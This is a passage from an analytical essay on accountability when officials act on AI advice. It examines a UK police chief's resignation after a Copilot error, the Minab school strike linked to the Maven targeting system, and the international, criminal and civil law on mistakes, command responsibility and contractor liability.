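On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that she had lost confidence in him. Westmidlands.news reported that she could not dismiss him, but he stepped down that month. He received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

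The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But MPs had first raised the subject five weeks earlier, and he could have asked whoever ran the search in that time. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

### Whether Copilot took any of the blame

Guildford did not try to shift the blame to Copilot, because until January he believed that nobody had used it. The case therefore can't show what happens when a leader openly blames bad AI advice, but few of the people who reacted treated the AI's role as a reason to be lenient once they learned about it.

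Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative who chairs another Commons committee, counted the AI error as part of a "catalogue of failure", according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). She also asked what other important decisions might depend on unverified AI output. Westminster Brief reported that Mahmood included Guildford's denial among the force's misleading communications. A commentator for UnHerd (2026) thought the admission strengthened allegations that the police had fabricated their case. It could just as easily weaken them, because an officer who wanted to deceive people would be unlikely to invent a match that any football fan could disprove, and a known fault of language models is a more innocent explanation.

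Some headlines attributed more of the responsibility to the software than the evidence supports. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* described that error as "behind" the ban, and Sky News's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) gave a similar impression. If blaming a machine reduced the blame on the people around it, such coverage should have helped Guildford, but he still lost his job. Participants in the experiment about the judge also blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less.

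The effect of the AI is hard to separate from everything else, because the admission and Cooke's findings became public on the same day. If Guildford had told MPs on 1 December that a member of staff had used Copilot without permission and nobody had checked the result, he would probably have faced only brief embarrassment. By January he also had to explain two false answers. Cooke's other findings might have ended his career anyway.

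The blame has since spread to people below him. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police misconduct, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure that anyone scrutinised the document for the advisory group. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

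The staff member could end up in something like a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure that many others could have prevented. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whoever made the search chose the tool, which the force had not authorised, and could easily have checked the answer. The IOPC is also investigating the people who passed the document on.

According to its announcement, the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban" the fans. The group had already made that decision on 16 October, so the description is true only of its second look at the question. A disciplinary panel would have to consider the two meetings separately, because nobody can be responsible for causing the first decision with a document written a week later.

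### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Some other counts exceed 170. It is fairly well established that the United States was responsible. Several news organisations have quoted US officials confirming this, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the military's own investigators had reached that conclusion.

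The AI system is the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir. It combines satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence, and uses AI to search them for possible targets. Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once and can prepare them in advance, so reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds to consider the school. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target is extremely short.

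The intelligence about the school seems to have been years out of date. Prospect reported that satellite images from 2013 show the site was once part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to GZERO Media, the US military apparently thought it was hitting a Guards naval base nearby. An old record that labelled the site as military would therefore have been correct when it was written. If nobody updated the record, a system could process it as designed and still recommend bombing a school.

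The reports that AI contributed to the mistake rest on weaker evidence. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline presents AI as the only cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

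O'Connor mentions another alleged cause, that people ignored warnings. This could matter more for assigning blame than anything Maven did. If an analyst warned that the site was a school and a commander attacked it anyway, the commander bears most of the responsibility. If the warning sat in a database that nobody had time to open, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set up the process.

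The phrase "over-reliance on AI" similarly leaves open who is to blame for trusting a system too much. An officer who approved a target after a quick glance might have relied on Maven too heavily, and so might the leaders who decided how many people would be available to check its output. A month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, and Erfan says that cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. If those cuts contributed to the strike, over-reliance on AI was partly a policy, and an inquiry that stopped at the officer who approved the target would miss the people who set that policy. Filler has this kind of choice in mind when he says that institutions create their own responsibility gaps.

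### What the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic have said

President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike long before the American investigation was complete, according to Erfan. The military opened that investigation in March and interviewed service members who had been involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

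Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a September article in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

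All of these statements and Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site could be true together. Software that works properly can make a terrible recommendation from old data, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had mostly done what they were programmed to do. A person could then have approved the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded US forces in the region, said in October that he believes this is what happened, though his opinion is not a finding.

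Amodei's uncertainty is also plausible, because a company whose model runs inside another firm's military system may not see what users ask it. Anthropic was on bad terms with its customer as well. By early March, Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, according to *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026).

But even if everyone is telling the truth, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell who was responsible. Palantir's defence doesn't rule out the data or the users as possible causes, and Amodei's shifts responsibility to an unnamed person who approved the target. Only the military can say who that person was, what they saw on the screen and whether they had time to question it.

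American officials have been more willing to discuss AI when it made them look good. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, praised the "advanced AI tools" that were helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that in June the government disclosed its use of Grok for strikes on Iran while supporting Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit. Neither statement was about Minab, but a government that credits AI with speeding up its attacks will struggle to persuade people that AI is irrelevant when one of those attacks kills children.

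### Blaming AI before the evidence is in

GZERO Media makes the opposite complaint, that people focus on AI when something goes wrong even without evidence that anyone used it. Within days of the strike, Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven was involved, when the known cause was outdated intelligence. Bloomberg's later reporting suggests this was a good question. But asking whether the military used AI is different from showing that the strike would not have happened without it.

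Militaries have made similar mistakes without AI. O'Connor compares Minab to the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. An AI system that copies the existing way of working can make the same mistakes faster. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so their suppliers don't provide them. If he is right, the people who decided what to buy share responsibility for what Maven failed to show.

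Iran has cited the American use of AI to strengthen its case against the United States. In November, its ambassador to the United Nations complained to the Security Council about the "weaponization of AI" in the war. Iran would have condemned the strike anyway, so the complaint is weak evidence that using AI made the United States look worse, but it doesn't suggest that AI made the country look better.

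Trump and his vice-president have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. But those voters were judging an unpopular war, and their votes could not establish who had approved the attack on the school or why.

### How far the cases apply to a head of government

Neither case began with a leader asking a chatbot what to do. Guildford did not know that anyone had used Copilot, and the allegations about Minab concern a system that helped military staff choose targets after Trump had already decided to go to war. A president is responsible for that decision, and perhaps for the rules and staffing for choosing targets, but would not normally examine each of a thousand sites. Minab is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a president who had asked Grok whether to attack Iran.

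The police case is closer to that situation, though the stakes were much lower. Officials had weeks to make a controversial decision, and the AI's false claims came to them looking like ordinary staff work. The false report about the Chinese ship reached American commanders in the same way. Guildford's experience suggests that a prime minister should ask where the claims in a briefing came from before she acts on them, or at the latest before she answers questions about them.

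Her position would still differ from his because a chief constable has a home secretary above him who can publicly withdraw confidence in him, while a head of government has no such superior and often controls the release of the evidence. Guildford left his post within three months of the ban. In Birmingham, inspectors and MPs obtained the emails and recordings that showed how the false claims had spread, so they could criticise specific people for specific failures. Nearly nine months after Minab, anyone who blames Maven for the strike, or clears it, is still relying on unnamed officials or on the company that makes Maven.

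## What the law says about relying on AI advice

No treaty on the use of force makes AI advice a defence. The advice can still decide a case, because many legal rules depend on what a person believed or how carefully she checked. Its importance varies a good deal between bodies of law. The sinking of the cable ship can serve as a test case for each.

In the version in which everyone was honest, the navy's system rated the ship "minelayer, 80 per cent". The prime minister never received the developer's warning that the system sometimes mistook cable ships for minelayers, and her briefing said simply that the ship was laying mines. Suppose also that the ship belonged to a neutral country and the blockade had already led to fighting, so the laws of war applied.

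### The state answers for its officials

The neutral country would bring its claim against the state, not the prime minister. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers mostly treat as a statement of existing law, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. An organ can be a person or a body at any level of government. The prime minister and the navy are both organs, so sinking the ship was an act of the state, whatever tools they used to choose the target.

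An AI adviser is not a state organ, but a person gives the order, so the act can still be attributed to the state. Attribution is harder when a machine acts without anyone's approval. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests treating weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation much like state organs, so that the state that fields them is responsible for what they do.

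The state could not rely on force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. Bad advice did not make compliance impossible, because the navy could have held its fire at any moment. A government that installs an AI system also knows that the system will sometimes be wrong.

If the state loses, it owes reparation, usually money, and nobody goes to prison. This matters for the argument about mistakes, because a rule that would be harsh as a punishment may be fair for deciding who pays compensation for thirty deaths.

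### Self-defence and the honest mistake

The state's main legal argument would be self-defence. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think the right also covers an attack that is about to happen. According to *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, the prevailing view is that a state may lawfully strike first only if an attack is about to happen. The force must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if the state had no reasonable peaceful alternative, such as calling the ship by radio or sending a boat to look.

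In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice said that the requirement of necessity in the law of self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. It argued that the court should allow it "a measure of discretion" because it had believed in good faith that the attacks were necessary.

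The court then compared what the United States said in court with what it had done at the time. American officials had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on neutral shipping, but there was no evidence that they had complained about military activity on the platforms. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" that nobody had previously identified as a military target. Neither fact suggested that anyone had thought the attacks necessary. Judges could test the prime minister's claim in the same way. If the navy believed that the ship was laying mines, judges would expect it to have warned the ship off, or at least warned other ships about the mines.

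*Oil Platforms* didn't have to decide whether honest mistakes are also ruled out, though it is often quoted as if it did. An objective test could measure the attack against either the facts or what a reasonable government would have believed. The state would lose under the first reading, because there were no mines, but might win under the second.

In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a missile, killing all 176 people on board. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) sets out three possible rules for such cases. The law might excuse a state for any honest mistake, only for an honest mistake that was also reasonable, or for no mistake at all. The article points out that a mistake can clear an individual soldier without clearing the state, because the state's responsibility for an unlawful use of force does not depend on a guilty mind.

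Its main example closely resembles that of the cable ship. In 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found that no torpedo boats had been there and that the admiral was not justified in opening fire, but added that this did not discredit his ability or humanity. Russia paid compensation.

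Later practice is less clear. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States argued that its crew had honestly believed they were under attack, and several other governments seemed to accept that such a mistake might not break the law. The United States eventually paid the families but never admitted liability. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tentatively concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse a state, but only when it reacts defensively on the spot, with no time to deliberate.

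The case for excusing reasonable mistakes is that no state can be certain about an attack before it happens, so the right to act against an imminent attack would be of little use if the law required certainty. But the sailors did nothing wrong, and it seems odd to leave their families without compensation for someone else's error. The 2001 articles make a compromise possible, because they allow for compensation even when a circumstance such as self-defence excuses the act. But compensation without a finding of wrongdoing would probably not fully satisfy the families.

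AI advice makes the strict answer more attractive to some lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that opaque, autonomous systems can make a state's mental state impossible to determine, and that this pushes the law on force away from intentions and towards effects. The argument is weaker when a system only advises than when it acts alone. The prime minister had a belief about the ship, and investigators can find out what it was by questioning her and reading her briefing. But they may not find out why the system gave that answer, which bears on whether her belief was reasonable.

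*Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) gives the fullest account of how AI advice fits the law of self-defence. Roscini thinks that advice nobody can review is hard to reconcile with a strict and objective test. Arguably, a system that reported a 90 per cent chance of attack would at least have to give the grounds for that estimate.

A language model meets a requirement to give reasons too easily, because it will produce grounds for any answer, and they need not describe the computation behind it. Reasons are useful to a government if it can check them against other evidence. For example, an officer with a radar record can confirm that "the ship has stopped four times over the shipping lane", and this would support the prime minister's case even if the model had reached its conclusion in some other way. But a ship repairing a cable also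 stops, so confirming the stops would not establish what the ship was doing.

Roscini also expects AI to raise the standard of care. A state must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available to it, so a system that makes more information available gives the state more to take into account. A government that owns a good ship-recognition system and doesn't consult it could be worse off in court than one that never had it. The same reasoning applies to the warning about cable ships in the developer's manual. The warning was available to the navy, so the prime minister's not having seen it helps her personally but does little to help the state.

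Some scholars have proposed letting states strike earlier if AI can predict attacks better than people can. Roscini objects that a forecast, however good, is only a probability, and that a state with a long warning has more time to resolve the dispute peacefully. The second objection would hold even if the forecasts were perfect. A prime minister who learns in March that an attack will come in September has six months for diplomacy, sanctions and stronger defences, so an earlier warning makes it harder to call an immediate strike necessary.

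Roscini is less convincing about the software's limits. He doubts that anyone could translate ideas like reasonableness into code, and writes that AI systems cannot reason abstractly. This was a fair criticism of systems built from explicit rules, but current language models can discuss whether a blockaded state had reasonable alternatives in as much detail as a government lawyer. They can also be wrong, and a state that acts on their advice is responsible for the result, just as it would be if the advice had come from a lawyer.

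The International Court of Justice can hear only disputes that both states have agreed to submit. Iran got its case against the United States heard through a 1955 commercial treaty. The court rejected the American claim of self-defence, but Iran received nothing because the court also found that the attacks had not interfered with trade between the two countries, which the treaty protected.

### Crimes that require intent

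Criminal law is much more lenient toward people who make mistakes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, gives heads of government no immunity before that court. But a conviction generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, for a result such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required mental state.

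Aggression is the crime closest to a decision to go to war. Only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The attack must be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, so sinking one ship probably would not qualify. The leader must also have known the facts that made the attack unlawful. A president who invaded a neighbour because AI advice had convinced him that the neighbour was about to invade could argue that he didn't know those facts.

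The prime minister would more likely be accused of the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. She meant to sink the ship and kill the people aboard, but she believed they were laying mines for the enemy, which would have made them a lawful target. If the judges accepted that she believed this, they would acquit her.

Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. On paper, a leader who fully believes an untested chatbot has as good a defence as one who checked everything. Judges may not accept that a leader was so trusting, especially if the claimed belief is absurd. But fluent, confident advice makes a foolish belief more credible, because it gives the court a plausible explanation of how the leader came to hold it.

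Reckless leaders are harder to classify. A person is reckless if she knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification, for instance by attacking a ship that she thinks may well be civilian. In the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, International Criminal Court judges read Article 30 as excluding recklessness and requiring near certainty that the crime would result. But in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

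The cases in the following table differ in what the prime minister believed when she gave the order. They cover only her mistake and leave out the peaceful alternatives.

| Her belief about the ship | State liable if no mistake excuses it | State liable if a reasonable mistake excuses it | War crime, on the narrow reading of Article 30 | War crime, if recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
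| A minelayer, after proper checks | Yes | No | No | No |
| A minelayer, because she trusted an untested system | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Quite possibly a cable ship | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Certainly a cable ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the main concern with AI advice. Even a rule against recklessness would not cover a leader who trusted the machine so much that she never noticed the risk. She could be convicted only if the law punished negligence, which international criminal law very rarely does.

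Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the idea that gaps in accountability are inevitable. Bo argues that the word "mistake" too often hides a failure of the whole system for choosing targets, in which each person can blame someone else's part of the work. This answers the usual response to worries about AI, which is that soldiers have always made innocent mistakes and nobody prosecutes those either. Bo expects courts to move towards asking what risks the accused could foresee and understand, and to pay more attention to people who failed to supervise a system. Bo also warns, citing Elish's work on aviation, that courts may blame the nearest operator. These are predictions, because when Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an attack in which AI had helped choose the target.

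*Defences to Criminal Liability*, a textbook chapter, notes that defendants after the Second World War commonly pleaded superior orders together with duress and military necessity. An accused person could not establish the defence of superior orders by describing an AI's recommendation as an order, because an AI adviser is not a superior and no soldier or minister has a legal duty to obey it.

### Can a commander have a digital subordinate?

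The main exception to the requirement of intent is command responsibility, under which superiors can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if she "should have known" that her forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and she failed to take reasonable steps. This standard appeals to lawyers who worry about AI because it requires only negligence.

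*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders must already train their subordinates, prevent them from committing crimes and discipline them if they do. For a machine, training would mean designing and testing it to respect the laws of war, and prevention would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for it. Commanders must also seek out reasonably available information and may not simply accept a subordinate's assurances, so Scharf and Bazzy argue that they may not blindly accept a machine's recommendations either.

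This is a sensible description of what a careful commander does, but it has a serious legal difficulty, because Article 28 applies when subordinates commit crimes. A machine can't commit one because it lacks the intent the Statute requires, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI has no capacity for intent. The prosecution can't rely on the human subordinates' actions either if the machine misled them too. The officer who fired on the cable ship believed it was a minelayer, so he committed no war crime, and the prime minister can't be liable for failing to prevent one. A court could avoid this problem only by inventing a crime that a machine can commit, and criminal courts are supposed to be reluctant to extend the law against a defendant.

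Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, since their choices shape which targets the system proposes. But a commander must legally have effective control over her forces, and a programmer who left the company two years before an attack has no control over the forces that carry it out. Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal would extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This may work better because it depends on what the accused knew and did. They prefer both approaches to strict liability, which would convict people regardless of what they knew.

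Article 28 also favors heads of government by setting a higher bar for civilian superiors, who are guilty only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A prime minister who acts as a military commander in practice could face the stricter negligence standard that applies to commanders, but one who approves a proposal from her admirals probably would not. So the negligence standard, which makes command responsibility seem suited to decisions based on AI advice, may not apply to the most powerful decision-maker.

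The article's best example, which Scharf and Bazzy present as a case of AI complicating accountability, can be judged without treating the AI as a digital subordinate. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to analyse the telephone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings to be sure of killing him. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. The AI only estimated Biari's location, and the warnings about the buildings came from people. Anyone who approved the strike knowing of those warnings would have to defend their own judgment that the deaths were not excessive, and could not do so by pointing to the accuracy of the AI's estimate.

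### What a reasonable commander does with a warning

Judges who review an attack under the laws of war usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In Galić, the standard was a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of that information. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, for laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was mistaken, but the tribunal judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

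The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two Dutch officers who are also professors, points out that much of the difficulty in such rules comes from words like "feasible" and "excessive", which were vague long before AI, and that people are quick to make AI the scapegoat. But AI also changes what is feasible. If the navy can run a second check on a ship's identity in ten seconds, a commander who skips it will struggle to explain why.

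Suppose the system had warned the prime minister that the ship might be a cable layer. The warning would not have bound her, and she might have had good reasons to reject it, for example if a patrol boat had seen mines going over the side. But if she rejected it without a reason, the warning would make her mistake look unreasonable, and a prosecutor could use it to show that she knew of the risk. Her case would then move from the second row of the table to the third.

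An AI system's reassurance helps a commander's defense less than a warning helps the prosecutor's case. A commander who receives a warning can usually wait or look again, and little is lost unless the danger is immediate. After a reassurance she may stop looking, which the reassurance can justify only if the system is reliable at this particular task and she has reason to know it.

She also has to understand what its reliability means. Suppose a system recognises 95 per cent of minelayers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other ships, and that one ship in fifty in the area is laying mines. Out of 1,000 ships, it will flag 19 of the 20 minelayers and 49 of the 980 others, so only 19 of the 68 flagged ships, or 28 per cent, are minelayers. If half the ships were laying mines, the same alarm would be right 95 per cent of the time. A reasonable prime minister can't be expected to do this calculation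 during a crisis, but she can ask how often the alarm has been false, and her staff ought to be able to tell her.

The long-run risk is that courts will start to treat reliance on such systems as reasonable simply because every navy relies on them. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to affirm that AI does not lower the standard of civilian protection. It fears that armed forces will substitute probabilities for the judgments the law requires, and that the standard will fall. The standard could also rise, as Roscini expects, if courts judge commanders by what they could have learned from the best tools. Which way it moves may depend largely on whether the first important case concerns a commander who trusted an AI system or one who ignored it.

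### Surrendering the decision

Domestic law has an older rule against officials letting someone else make their decisions. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company asked for permission to dig gravel on good farmland near London. The housing minister refused because his policy was not to allow such digging if the agriculture minister objected. The English High Court quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister. He could consider his colleague's view but could not give him a veto.

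On that reasoning, a minister may follow an AI adviser every time, as long as she considers each case herself. She may not adopt a rule that she will never approve a strike, a visa or a gravel pit unless the system recommends it. The principle is clear but easy to evade. The housing minister lost because he stated the policy in his letter. It is much harder to catch a minister who always agrees with the machine and signs a sentence saying that she has considered all the circumstances.

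In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin set few conditions on judges' use of risk scores. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a drive-by shooting, citing his scores from COMPAS, the program that Wenzelburger studied in Eau Claire County. Loomis complained that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. The court ruled against him. It said a score might breach his rights if it were the deciding factor, but a judge could use it as one tool among several and should feel free to disagree with it. It also required that judges receive a written statement of the program's possible shortcomings.

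The court accepted that the score was not determinative because the sentencing judge had explained that other factors supported the sentence. That test is weak because a score can lengthen a sentence that other factors also support. If those factors alone would have led to five years and the score made it six, the score determined the sixth year. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter critical of the ruling, makes the more basic objection that people who can't see the reasons for a prediction can't know how much weight to give it, so requiring them to weigh it doesn't solve the problem. The chapter concludes that institutions should keep such tools out of decisions until they can show that the tools use the right factors in the right way.

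For the cable ship, the *Loomis* approach would favour the prime minister if she had considered anything besides the system's assessment, such as the ship's course or its failure to answer the radio. But a court would probably never reach that question, because judges in many countries refuse to review decisions to use force. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Bill Clinton said was linked to chemical weapons. The owners, who said it made only medicine, sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, holding that judges could not second-guess such a decision. English courts treat decisions to send troops abroad similarly. The rule against surrendering discretion therefore has the least force in decisions to go to war, where the stakes are highest, and more force in the lesser decisions that lead up to war, such as those on export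 licences and sanctions.

### A president may not need a defence

If the United States had attacked the cable ship, its president would have had stronger protection than a defense of mistake. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Ordering the navy to sink a ship is clearly an official act, so a prosecutor would probably never get to challenge the quality of the AI's advice.

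The ruling also limits the evidence a prosecutor can use. Courts may not examine a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. Even in a prosecution for unofficial acts, the prosecutor generally may not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers to probe an official act for which he is immune. Suppose a president asked a chatbot which target would most improve his poll ratings. The question would be strong evidence of a corrupt motive, but that motive would not make an official order unofficial, and a jury might never see the exchange.

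Only the president has this immunity, and it applies only in American courts. It doesn't cover the aide who typed the question or the officer who fired, and it doesn't stop Congress from impeaching the president. It also doesn't affect the neutral country's claim, because a state cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach of international law. Most prime ministers have no comparable immunity from prosecution at home, although other countries' courts generally cannot try a sitting head of government.

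### Could AI advice work like legal advice?

In American law, a leader accused of knowingly breaking the law can point out in her defense that a lawyer told her the act was legal. She has to show that she gave the lawyer all the important facts, sought the advice in good faith before acting, and then followed it. The lawyer's advice is evidence that she lacked a guilty mind, so this defense works only for crimes that require her to know she was breaking the law.

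The best-known use of legal advice as protection came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote secret memos concluding that the CIA could lawfully use methods such as waterboarding on prisoners. The department withdrew the most notorious memo in 2004. In 2005 Congress made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in judging whether interrogators knew their actions were unlawful. In 2009 the Obama administration said it would not prosecute those who had followed the advice. An investigation into those who might have gone beyond it ended in 2012 without charges.

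Critics saw this as proof that a government can give itself legal permission. But Justice Department investigators found that two of the lawyers had committed professional misconduct, which could have led to the loss of their licences. A senior official later reduced the finding to poor judgment. The protection assumes that lawyers will sometimes say no because they have a reputation and a licence to lose.

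Advice from a language model meets these conditions poorly. A prime minister who asks a model whether she may lawfully sink the ship has probably not told it everything relevant, because much of that is secret or because she doesn't know what a lawyer would need to know. She can also ask repeatedly. If the model gives the answer she wants three times out of ten, she can get it within minutes, and no one will know about the other answers unless someone keeps a record. Consulting ten government lawyers to find three who agree with her would take longer, and more people would know about it. No professional body can discipline the model for telling her what she wanted to hear.

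Courts might come to accept a leader's reliance on a model's legal advice in some circumstances, for instance if the government's own lawyers had tested the system and reviewed its answer, though she would then be relying on the lawyers. The model's advice might be more useful to a prosecutor, since a leader who received a clear warning that an attack was illegal would find it hard to say that she had never considered the possibility. Whether anyone could obtain the exchange depends on what records exist and whether they are privileged.

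The system that misjudged the cable ship gave advice about facts, not law. A report that a ship is laying mines can support a defence of mistake of fact. The distinction matters before the International Criminal Court, where a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is normally no defence. A leader tried there would do better to argue that, because of the system's advice, she was mistaken about the ship rather than about the law.

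### Suing the company that made the system

The sailors' families might sue the company instead. It probably has money and lacks state immunity, and the families would not need to prove intent in a civil court. But companies that supply armed forces have strong legal protections, at least in the United States.

One defense for military contractors comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot had drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards and could not be pushed open against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. Under that test, the developer of the cable ship system would have a strong defense because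 it put the warning in the manual. The integrator who left the warning off the screen might also be safe, since naval officers had asked for the simpler display. But the test is harder to apply to a neural network than to a helicopter hatch, because a navy can't approve in advance everything a model has learned the way it can approve a drawing of a hatch.

The families of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. Aegis had combined radar data into a picture for the crew, much as an AI adviser might. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both the government and the companies, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people a military targets in combat, even by mistake. American courts have since disagreed about how far the government's wartime immunity protects contractors.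 The families would have struggled even without that immunity, because the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misread it.

European law is moving the other way for ordinary products. A new EU directive makes companies liable, without proof of fault, for deaths caused by defects in software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can't reduce what it owes the victims by showing that someone else's action contributed. If the directive applied to the cable ship, the prime minister's order would not relieve the developer of liability. But nobody has tested the directive on military software, and a system that is right most of the time and warns users about cable ships may not be defective.

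Criminal charges against the company are even less likely. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, and a person who supplies the means for a crime is normally guilty as an accessory only if her purpose was to facilitate it. An engineer who hoped the system would recognise ships correctly did not have that purpose.

The company's contract with the navy would probably settle the rest. Such contracts often limit what a supplier must pay and state that the customer remains responsible for how it uses the product. These terms protect the company from claims by the government, and the prime minister's opponents could quote them as written notice that the decision was hers.

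## What elected bodies and intelligence overseers can find out

In August 2013 the British government wanted to join air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. It published a short assessment from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which sums up secret intelligence for ministers. The committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian regime was responsible. MPs debated the evidence and the aims of the strikes, then rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. The prime minister, David Cameron, held the vote and accepted the result, though no law obliged him to do either.

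Democratic control of force is rarely this neat, and it often begins only after the fighting has started. But it always requires a leader to give reasons, legislators to have some way to test those reasons, and voters or a parliament to be able to remove a leader whose reasons turn out to be bad.

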